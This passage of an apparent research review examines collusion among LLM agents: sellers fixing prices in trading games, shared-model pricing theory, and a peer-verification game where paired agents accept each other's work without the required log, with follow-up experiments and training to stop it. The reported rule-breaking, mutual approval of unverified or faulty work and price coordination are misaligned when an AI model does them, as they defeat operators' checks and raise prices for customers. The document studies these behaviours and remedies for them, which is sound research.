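| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 57% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 51% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral AI | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 (no reasoning) | Anthropic | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no reasoning) | Anthropic | 32% |
| Grok 3 Mini | xAI | 30% |
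| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 26% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 23% |
| Grok 3 (no reasoning) | xAI | 19% |

Many of the quoted messages are plain price-fixing. A Grok 4 seller proposed, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", and told the others what to ask. The ranking is much less reliable than the quotations, because a language model did all the scoring, including for its own games. The post does not report how many games each model played, or whether the cartels raised anyone's profit.

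The scores also mix agreements among sellers with agreements between a seller and a buyer. When the experimenters blocked messages between agents of the same role, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged with a buyer to ask 40 and bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge gave this 9 out of 10. An exchange might well forbid prearranged trades, but most bargaining ends with a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is quite different from sellers agreeing among themselves.

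The prompt may have made the agents less cautious, since it described them as pure execution algorithms and described risk checks as another system's job. The post suggests adding an explicit rule against coordinating prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a similar instruction in a pricing game, telling agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. The instruction weakened collusion in most conditions but made almost no difference in one.

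### Two sellers advised by one model

Sellers can end up with high prices even if neither ever thinks about punishment. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, analyse two sellers that take pricing advice from the same model. Each charges a high or a low price, and the payoffs depend on a number r between 1 and 2. With r = 1.5, they are:

| | Seller 2: high | Seller 2: low |
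|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Seller 1: low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single round both sellers should charge the low price. In each round, the shared model is in a high-price mode with probability θ and otherwise in a low-price mode. Each seller independently receives advice that matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity, and the opposite advice otherwise. Both sellers follow the advice they get. From time to time, the developer retrains the model on both sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if high prices earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it if they earned less.

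Suppose θ = 0.5. If ρ = 0.9, both sellers charge the high price in 41% of rounds, both charge the low price in another 41%, and their prices differ in the remaining 18%. A seller then earns an average of (0.41 × 3 + 0.09 × 1.5)/0.5 = 2.73 in rounds where it charges the high price and 2.27 in rounds where it charges the low price, so retraining favours high prices. If ρ = 0.7, prices differ in 42% of rounds. A seller then averages 2.37 with the high price and 2.63 with the low price, so retraining favours low prices.

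The change comes at a critical fidelity of

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

which is about 0.79 when r = 1.5. Below it, θ falls to zero wherever it starts. Above it, the outcome depends on the starting point. At ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with θ below about 0.08 ends up advising low prices, and one that starts anywhere above that ends up at about 0.92. Both sellers then charge high in three-quarters of rounds. With perfect fidelity, θ rises to 1 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

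The retraining in effect treats a correlation as causal. High prices look profitable because when one seller is advised to charge a high price, its rival usually is too. The high prices last because the sellers follow the model's advice, even though a seller that ignored it and charged a low price would raise its own payoff from 3 to 3.5, and no threat of punishment deters it from doing so.

So the discount condition and the number of future rounds a seller expects are irrelevant here. The result instead depends heavily on the assumptions that the sellers use the same model, follow its advice and feed their profits back into its training. Cao and Hu argue that firms raise ρ when they set a model's sampling temperature near zero to get reproducible answers. But a lower temperature might also stop the shared mode from varying, which their theoretical model treats separately. They do not test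 the mechanism on an actual language model.

In the June revision of the same paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) replace "collusion" in the title with the more neutral "supracompetitive pricing". They conclude that anything that weakens the link between the model's tendency and the sellers' prices, such as using several providers, favours competition. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) use a different formal model and find that consumers fare worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated.

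### Cooperation and the appeal to fairness

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that agents running on Gemini Pro cooperated where equilibrium theory predicts they would not, and attribute this to the agents' reasoning about fairness. In one of their games, two agents each choose a quantity, and the profit per unit is 15 minus the total. In the one-round equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. If both reduce their quantity to 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents started at 5, and by round 5 both had cut their quantity to 3.75. When firms restrict output like this, their customers pay higher prices, even if the firms are being fair to each other.

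Because the prompts announced the number of rounds, backward induction predicts the one-round equilibrium quantity of 5 in every round, although that equilibrium is usually the wrong benchmark for a repeated game. The early cooperation contradicts this prediction, but the end of the game fits it better. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and played its exact best response in the last round. An agent that cared about fairness for its own sake would have had no reason to stop cooperating then.

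The researchers also forced one agent to overproduce in round 6. The other went back to producing 5, then returned to 3.75 once its opponent had cut its output sharply. This is the clearest sign of punishment and forgiveness in any of these studies, but the agents may have been following instructions. In the companion game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt that produced cooperation included an explanation of how both sides would gain from low bids, and instructions to match a low bid and punish exploitation. Agents prompted to seek profit in the current round alone played the equilibrium. Those prompted to seek total profit, without the hints, changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

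Yao and colleagues offer another argument that agents cooperate out of concern for fairness. Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see each member's choice but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, although an agent's profit depends only on its own choice and the total. But the agents that saw only the total did not know how many opponents they had, so they could not calculate a fair share or the quantity that would maximise joint profit. The result therefore does not show whether they behaved erratically because they cared about fairness or because they could not do the calculation.

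### Separating punishment from imitation

A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war can look identical to one that just copies its rival. Forcing the rival to undercut won't show which is which, because both sellers lower their prices in response and raise them again when the rival does. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes pairs in which a larger model set a high price and a smaller one followed, and the smaller model could have been doing either. Cao and Hu mention another possibility from Abada and Lambin, who studied older pricing algorithms and propose that high prices come from poor exploration rather than sophisticated punishment.

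These explanations make different predictions in other experiments:

| Experiment | Seller deterred by punishment | Seller that copies prices | Seller that explores too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted rival always charges the monopoly price | Undercuts once it sees no retaliation | Keeps matching | Undercuts late or never |
| A scripted rival charges more than the monopoly price | Does not follow | Follows, and loses profit | Stays near its earlier price |
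| The chance of another round falls below the threshold | Cuts its price | No change | No change |
| Play continues for thousands of rounds | Price stays high | Price stays high | Price drifts down |

Some results suggest that high prices come from copying or poor exploration. GPT-4 agents sometimes priced above the monopoly level, although both would have earned more by charging less, and Keystone's prices fell when play lasted longer. The messages in Anthropic's private channel suggest strategic pricing instead, since they refer to a price war.

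Written reasoning alone is not enough to decide between them. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its stated reasoning did not reflect how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best reflected its pricing also kept prices above equilibrium.

The easiest of these experiments to run would be the one with a scripted rival that always charges the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues can already reset a run to any round and change one thing, so they could take two agents that have settled on a high price, replace one with the scripted rival, and see whether the other ever learns that it can undercut without retaliation.

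## Paired agents that approve each other's work against the rules

A worker and the inspector who checks its work can gain at their employer's expense by agreeing on a favourable report, much as sellers gain at their customers' expense by fixing prices. Economists have a theory of when such deals benefit both sides. In recent experiments, language models had the chance to approve each other's work in violation of an explicit rule. Most did so, though often without any deal.

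### Side deals between a worker and an inspector

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an employer, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the employer cannot see how many of the worker's pieces are faulty, so the supervisor tests a sample and reports the number. A supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying, so the employer can rely on the report and cut the worker's pay for each fault. This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor for a better report.

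An executor and a verifier gain by colluding whenever a favourable report brings them more in total than an honest one. Suppose the web shop's executor loses 6 points for each fault the verifier reports, and the verifier earns the same whatever it reports. If the executor gives up 2 points to do the verifier a favour worth 2 points in return for hiding a fault, the executor gains 4 points overall and the verifier gains 2. The shop can prevent this by giving the verifier at least 6 points for each fault it reports, because hiding a fault saves the executor only 6. A bonus of 4 would be too small, since a favour worth 5 would still leave each of them 1 point better off.

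The bonus gives the verifier a reason to invent faults unless it has to provide evidence of them. It also fails if the verifier and executor can agree before the work starts on how to share whatever the shop pays, since the executor can then be careless and take a cut of the bonuses. In Tirole's most extreme example, where the pair can make such an agreement and the employer sees only that the goods arrived, the supervisor is useless at any wage.

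Tirole expects most favours to be non-monetary and argues that long relationships help to enforce such deals. This would explain why organisations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the supervisor stops monitoring instead of misreporting what it found. Two language-model agents that review each other could make either kind of deal without payment, by approving each other's work.

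### The peer-verification game

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had two agents review each other's work in a ten-episode game. In every episode, each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function matches its specification or answering a question from a database. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

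Each agent must base its verdict on the other agent's complete raw log, an exact record of every tool call it made. But an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, 1,000 in all, and logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting the other's work.

A verdict is correct if it matches whether the work was right, and each correct verdict earns both agents 10 points. The agents' prompt includes an instruction to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". After each episode, the agents see their points and whether each verdict was correct, then write a private reflection. They remember all of this in later episodes.

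An acceptance is unverified if it is made without the complete log, and Shi, Zhang and Yang call an episode collusive when both agents' acceptances are unverified. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that, across ten models, collusion occurred at least once in 94% of sequences and in 66% of all episodes. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the first figure as 93.6% in *PROVE*. They also rescored ten of the 50 task sequences from the published records, which gives the percentages below. A pair counts as settled if both agents accept from the sixth episode or earlier, with at most one exception afterwards.

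| Model | Episodes with mutual acceptance | Pairs with at least one | Pairs that settled into it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 91.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72 | 100 | 90 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68 | 100 | 90 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56 | 90 | 60 | 82.0 |
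| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 100 | 60 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 90 | 70 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 40 | 10 | 86.0 |

The first three columns average 62.9%, 92% and 77%, close to the newspaper's 66%, 94% and 79% for the whole experiment.

Rzeczpospolita also describes three ways in which pairs reached mutual acceptance. In 90% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's trials, the agents openly negotiated it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5%) tried accepting, and the other followed once that earned points. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often (68%) decided to disregard the rule without discussing it with each other.

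### What accepting earns

Suppose 90% of the work is correct and an agent has no other information about its partner's answer. Accepting is then the correct verdict 90% of the time and earns 9 points on average, while rejecting earns 1. Both agents also receive the points for the partner's verdict, so the expected payoffs for one episode are:

| | B: accept | B: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **A: accept** | 18, 18 | 10, 10 |
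| **A: reject** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |

An agent scores 8 points more by accepting, whatever the other agent does. Mutual acceptance is therefore the only equilibrium of a single episode, and it also gives the highest total score. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that accepting scores higher whenever the work is more likely to be right than wrong.

No agent in this game gains by rejecting work, so repetition isn't needed to explain why accepting it is advantageous. The folk theorem matters for sellers because each could gain in the short term by undercutting the others. Tirole's side payments are also unnecessary here, because the reviewer already receives a higher payoff for a favourable verdict.

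In the runs that Luo and colleagues did with Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted in the first episode, but every agent had done so at least once by the sixth. If the agents were simply maximising points, they should have accepted from the start. Repeated episodes give them feedback. An agent that follows the rule is told after most episodes that it "reached the wrong verdict", because its partner's work was correct. After one such episode, 30% of the agents still rejecting accepted in the next, and after a third such episode, 83% did.

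In the published Qwen3.6 records, 98 of 100 agents wrote a private reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted unverified work. Agents that were still rejecting work switched to accepting at their next verdict in 63.8% of cases after a reflection that relaxed the rule, and in 11.4% after any other reflection. The reflection may have caused the change or only recorded it.

Payoffs also don't explain the differences between models. All ten models solved between 82% and 91.5% of their tasks, so accepting was worth about the same to each, yet mutual acceptance ranged from 14% to 85% of episodes. Rzeczpospolita reports another result that is even harder to explain as a simple pursuit of points. When the researchers rewarded acceptance whether or not the work was right, so that accepting would always have earned the full reward, mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72%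 to zero. The newspaper infers that agents break the rule only when they can justify it by a higher aim, such as judging the work correctly.

The feedback may be part of the reason paired agents approve each other's work against the rules. "You reached the wrong verdict" is accurate, but an agent that followed the rule may read it as a correction. The prompt also includes an instruction to use completed episodes to improve future ones. An experimenter could keep the points the same and change the feedback to "you followed the rule, but the work was correct". If acceptances dropped, the agents had been responding more to the apparent correction than to the reward.

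### Whether it is collusion

Collusion, as defined earlier, requires coordination. Some pairs did coordinate, such as one in which a Gemini agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Two Claude agents that separately decide to disregard the rule have not coordinated, even though they reach the same verdict.

Someone is worse off in both cases. In Luo's runs with the untrained model, 10.5% of verdicts accepted faulty work, or about one in seven acceptances. The operator didn't get the check they wanted. TeamBench's verifiers also approved faulty work, but nothing in their prompts rewarded them for it.

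Luo and colleagues tested whether an agent accepts its partner's work in return for having its own accepted. They paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to wait for the log. The trained agent rarely accepted, so an untrained agent that was returning favours should have stopped accepting too. It still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

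The agents also don't seem to protect each other. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived. An honest "no" took 10 points from the partner and none from the agent answering. No agent lied in 60 answers from pairs that had been accepting each other's work. In another test, an agent asked its partner to accept work that it admitted might be wrong. In one version it added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." The partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

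"Rule-breaking for reward" is therefore the better name for how most of this behaviour starts, and "collusion" fits the pairs that make an agreement.

A game that required collusion would make agents lose points for accepting each other's work. Suppose an agent earns 10 points when its partner accepts its work and loses 3 each time it accepts its partner's work without verifying it. If both accept, each gets 7 points, and if both reject, each gets 0, but an agent that rejects while its partner accepts gets 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so self-interested agents would accept only if they expected their partners to do the same in return, and if one agent stopped accepting, its partner should soon start rejecting its work.

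### After the reward stops

Cahyono used GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to study what keeps mutual acceptance going once it has started. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times from that point, making a different change each time, so each pair served as its own comparison. There were 15 histories per model, usually continued for five episodes. Each agent could send only two messages per episode instead of five.

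The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward and feedback stop without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward and feedback stop, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
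| Reward and feedback stop, memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the view that payoffs alone explain the agents' behaviour. These agents were notified that verdicts no longer earned rewards and that the verification protocol was unchanged. The rule was then the only reason to choose one verdict over the other, and it required rejection, but most pairs continued to accept. GPT-6 Luna's acceptance rate was about the same (59%) when Cahyono also deleted the instruction to maximise reward. The second row is weaker evidence because those agents were not told about the change and could have assumed that their verdicts still earned points.

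The unexplained penalty is a weak test because it makes accepting worse than rejecting only when the partner's work is faulty. If the work is correct, accepting earns 10 points and the penalty removes them, so the agent scores zero whether it accepts or rejects. With 90% of the work correct, an agent has a 66% chance of seeing no faulty work in the four episodes that Cahyono ran with the penalty, and would then see no loss from accepting. A penalty of 20 points would have made rejecting score higher in every episode.

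The audit message told agents that their acceptance had broken the rule. The points were the same as with the unexplained penalty, so the message's wording caused GPT-6 Luna's further drop from 66% to 19%. Gemini's smaller drop could be due to chance.

It is less clear what started the behaviour. The pairs in the last row never accepted, but they received neither points nor feedback on their verdicts. Showing which of the two matters would require giving some pairs feedback without points.

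Cahyono concludes that the agents had come to believe that a summary is enough evidence. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently thought of acceptance as the protocol. The agents may instead have been copying their own past verdicts. Cahyono tried to rule this out by telling pairs that had mostly rejected so far that a summary was now enough. Nearly all accepted at once. But this shows only that agents follow an explicit new rule, whereas the agents in the main experiment had been told that the rule had not changed.

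A small follow-up with five GPT-6 Luna histories varied how many past episodes the agents could remember. With a memory of two episodes, mutual acceptance stopped immediately, even though both agents had accepted in the most recent one. With a memory of five, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, it stayed at 72% over ten episodes. The agents seem to need a longer record in which acceptance earned points, since copying the latest verdict would not produce this pattern.

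Different models relied on different parts of that record. Deleting past messages ended mutual acceptance for GPT-6 Luna, cut it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the private reflections had little effect on any of the models, and mutual acceptance rates were between 66% and 100%. Reflections may therefore help agents start accepting each other's work, but agents may not need them to continue.

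Persistence also depends on the task. On five histories with database questions, telling GPT-6 Luna that the reward had stopped nearly ended mutual acceptance, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes. Cahyono selected pairs that had begun accepting within ten episodes, so pairs that started later might give up the behaviour more easily.

### After a partner is replaced

If long relationships sustain side deals, as Tirole argues, replacing one partner should disrupt the deals. Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, effectively replacing it with a new one. The table shows the percentage of verdicts in the next five episodes that were unverified acceptances.

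| Agent | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining agent, reward stopped | 73 | 99 | 56 |
| Newcomer, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomer, reward continuing | 40 | 79 | 49 |
| Agents in pairs with both replaced, reward continuing | 31 | 79 | 22 |

After the reward stopped, no two partners accepted each other's work again, but the remaining agent kept accepting work from a replacement partner that always rejected its work. Telling the remaining GPT-6 Luna agent that its partner had been replaced made no difference. The partner still had some influence, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their former partners, in 88% and 100% of verdicts respectively. Some replacements cited the rule when they rejected work, so the remaining agents may have been responding to that reminder rather than retaliating.

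Mutual acceptance often returned after Cahyono replaced one agent while the reward continued. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono replaced both agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs did so in both conditions. The return may have been faster because the old agent already accepted and only the newcomer had to learn to, rather than because the old agent recruited the newcomer. Only Gemini newcomers had a clearly higher acceptance rate than agents in fresh pairs.

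Mutual acceptance also returned when newcomers came from a different model, within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Replacing an agent is therefore a poor remedy while the game still rewards acceptance.

### Training agents to wait for the log

Luo and colleagues left the game unchanged and trained the agents instead. Their method, PROVE, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived. The agents still see the game's own points and feedback. The training reward for each verdict is:

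| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better, however reliable the partner is. Penalising only the acceptance of faulty work would be much harder to get right. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a wrong one −1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. If work is correct with probability p, rejecting without the log is better only when

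λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

More competent agents need a larger penalty to make them check each other. The penalty has to exceed 16 when 90% of the work is correct and 196 when 99% is.

Training also assigns rewards to the steps before a verdict. A reflection receives the reward of the agent's next verdict, and a message receives the average reward of both agents' verdicts. The steps of the task itself receive +1 if the agent's own answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Rewarding the task steps matters because the same model does the work and reviews it. After four training updates, a version without this task reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

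Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| Measure, when the log cannot fit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with mutual acceptance | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept faulty work | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The trained agents received the discouraging feedback more than three times as often as the untrained ones, because they kept rejecting. They relaxed the rule in 32% of the reflections that followed, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. When they did relax it, they went on to accept 9% of the time, compared with 72%. The effect also held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

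The trained model had lower rates of mutual acceptance than all ten models in the original study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, since only the trained model had practised this game. All the tests used the same game and the same kinds of task. The method also needs an automatic check that the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues used a string comparison, and they acknowledge that the method does not cover evidence that takes judgment to assess.

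An agent that always rejected would score perfectly when the log cannot fit, so the results from a version without that limit matter too. In that version, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once the complete log had arrived, almost the same as before training. They still accepted without the complete log in 33.0% of all verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Under a less strict check that ignored differences in formatting, this share fell from 35.0% to 21.0%.

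Following the rule also leads to more rejections of correct work when the log cannot fit. After training, 82% of verdicts rejected correct work, up from 25%, while acceptances of faulty work fell by 10 points. This trade-off is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty piece of work harms the operator at least 5.7 times as much as rejecting a good one.

Letting agents send the whole log avoids this trade-off. Cahyono did this with pairs that had been accepting each other's work, and planted faulty answers to see whether the agents would accept them. They did so in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases, but those episodes did not test whether they would accept good work. Luo's untrained agents accepted work without a complete log in almost half of their verdicts, even when there was room to send one. An operator would therefore have to make sure that the log reaches the reviewer, and not leave the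 two agents to decide whether to send it.

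## Teams made of copies of one model

In the peer-verification game, both Claude Opus 4.6 agents in a pair often disregarded the rule without discussing it. Their matching decisions are less surprising than they would be between two people, because both agents were copies of the same model.

Standard game theory assumes that players choose independently. A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand a change by one player at a time, and players that randomise do so separately. These assumptions fit copies of one model poorly. If ten copies receive the same prompt and the model nearly always answers it the same way, one copy will rarely change its choice while the other nine keep theirs, and a change to the prompt will affect all ten at once.

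### Three ways for copies to act alike

Copies make a correlated choice when they choose alike because they are the same model responding to similar input. They do not need to communicate or even know about each other. Agents make an agreement when they exchange messages and settle on what each will do. An agent reasons from similarity when it expects a copy to choose as it does and takes this into account in its own choice.

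Reasoning from similarity can change the best choice. Suppose copies of one model play the producer and the buyer from the first section, and they both cooperate or both defect with probability m. The producer then expects 3m + 1(1 − m) = 1 + 2m points from clean production and 2m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 2m from polluting, so clean production is better if m is above 0.75. Under standard game theory, this argument fails because the producer's choice does not cause the buyer's, and polluting earns one point more whatever the buyer does. Philosophers still dispute whether the argument is sound, but experimenters only need to know whether models reason this way.

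If a log records only actions, correlated choices by copies of one model can look like collusion. For example, two sellers may charge the same price because the same model advises them, and their log would look the same as if they had tacitly colluded. Messages can reveal an agreement, though not every agreement is collusion. To check for correlated choice, an experimenter can run each agent alone with the same prompt and history. If the separate runs match as often as the team's choices did, the team's matching choices are not evidence of coordination.

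### A resource that serves half the agents

Suppose ten agents share a resource that can serve five of them per round. If each requests it independently with probability 0.5, six or more do so in about 38% of rounds and overload it. If all ten make the same decision and always request it, they overload it every round. If they make the same decision but request it with probability 0.5, average demand is still five, but the resource is overloaded in half the rounds and idle in the other half.

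Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the cases in between. If N agents each request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the ten agents, the variance of total demand is 2.5 if their choices are independent, 4.75 if the correlation between them is 0.1, and 25 if they are identical. The best arrangement has a negative average correlation. For example, if five agents request in odd rounds and the other five in even rounds, demand is always five. Identical copies cannot arrange this unless something distinguishes them, such as a different number in each prompt.

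Mori and Johnson tested groups of three or four agents that saw recent demand but could not communicate. An agent earned a point for requesting when there was enough capacity or for staying away during an overload, and otherwise lost a point. The table shows results for four agents and a capacity of two. I calculated the last row from the payoffs.

| Agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |
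| Smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
| Independent, each requesting with probability 0.5 | 31.25% |
| Independent, in the one-round equilibrium | 57% |

The paper's 31.25% benchmark comes from setting average demand equal to capacity. But the agents had instructions to maximise their own points. An agent that makes a request wins if at most one of the other three does too, and an agent that stays away wins only if all three others make requests. These chances are equal when each agent makes a request with probability 0.65, which gives the 57% figure. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish independent players, and only the larger ones did worse.

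The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personas and methods of adding randomness varied between runs along with model size. The paper's data on individual agents also fit poorly with the 72.5% overload rate. Its large-model experiments with groups of four had 20 agents, and 19 of them fell into a cluster of 42 agents. On average, agents in that cluster requested during an overload in 20.6% of rounds. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so at a 72.5% overload rate the 20 agents would have to average at least 54%. If the 72.5% comes from these experiments, the two results cannot both be right.

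Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronises the agents' requests, but their runs with three agents, a capacity of one and the same persona for every agent showed little correlation from round to round. Overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload the resource in 90% of rounds, so optimism alone could explain the highest figure. Correlation across rounds can also fail to detect identical behaviour, because if every copy requests in every round, their choices never vary and there is no correlation to measure.

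### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic gives several examples of agents running the same model making similar choices. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

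In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Correlated choice is the most likely explanation, though selfish agents running on different models could also defect together if they all knew which round was the last. The result isn't collusion as defined earlier, because no agent gained. It is also poor evidence that the agents reasoned from their similarity, since an agent that expected its copies to defect if it did would have had a reason to cooperate.

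In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Copies may flood a queue faster because they all think of the same tactic, but a group of different models could flood it too, because each agent improves its chances by asking more often than the others. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, which would solve the problem in this case.

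### How group size changes a shared bias

Copies can also become more alike by interacting. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last five interactions, and the game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group.

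To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, and then drew choices from those probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave similar results. Interaction changed the models' initial biases in three ways:

- It amplified some biases. For "American" and "Mexican", groups chose the word that single agents preferred, but more reliably.
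- It created others. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.
- It reversed some. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

In a small group, the word that happens to get ahead early on usually wins. Chance averages out in a large group, so the result depends more on how the model responds to a history containing both words. A model may prefer one word when its memory is empty but favour the other once it has seen both, which would explain the reversals.

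The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Larger groups were not always more uniform, since large Llama groups often failed to reach a consensus on "less" and "more". Testing three agents may therefore not show what a thousand will do. A log of the thousand could also look as if they had agreed on a convention, although each agent had only responded to one partner at a time. Flint and colleagues simulated only groups of a single model, so it is not yet known whether mixed groups behave the same way.

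### Forecasts in a network-effect game

In some games, agents need to share an expectation about the whole group. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, had 50 GPT-5 agents forecast how many of them would join something at a price p. Each agent had a different private value for joining, from 0 to 49, and gained an extra β for each participant. If the N agents with the highest values join, the last of them has a value of 50 − N. It breaks even when 50 − N + βN = p, so the equilibrium number of participants is

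N = (50 − p)/(1 − β)

In this equilibrium, all agents make the same forecast and it comes true. Without any history, the GPT-5 agents forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Their root-mean-square error was 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75. Forecasts under strong network effects were therefore only slightly better than guessing 25 at every price, which would have produced an error of 17.1. One possible reason is that, under the formula, raising the price by 1 removes 1.3 participants when β is 0.25 but four when it is 0.75, so the same misjudgement about price leads to three times the error.

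The agents' forecasts depended on past rounds, although the equilibrium at a given price does not. When prices rose steadily and agents had the longest memory, the error fell to 2.2 with weak network effects and 5.2 with strong ones. When prices swung back and forth, closing in on the middle, the error with strong effects was still 13.9. The agents may have been extending a trend instead of working out the equilibrium. A sudden jump in price after a steady rise could test this.

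This experiment also shows that copies of one model can make widely different forecasts. Agents with higher private values tended to predict more participants, as if generalizing from their own situation. Different contexts were enough to make the copies' forecasts differ, even though identical forecasts would have been an advantage in this game.

### Telling an agent that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told some agents that they were playing against their own model and others that their opponent was "another AI agent". The agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game like the one described earlier, with 10 points per round and the same multiplier of 1.6. With two players, a player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player should again give nothing. But if its opponent is a copy that is certain to match its contribution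 of c points, each player ends the round with 10 + 0.6c points and should give all ten. If agents reason from similarity, telling a selfish agent that it faces itself should raise its contribution.

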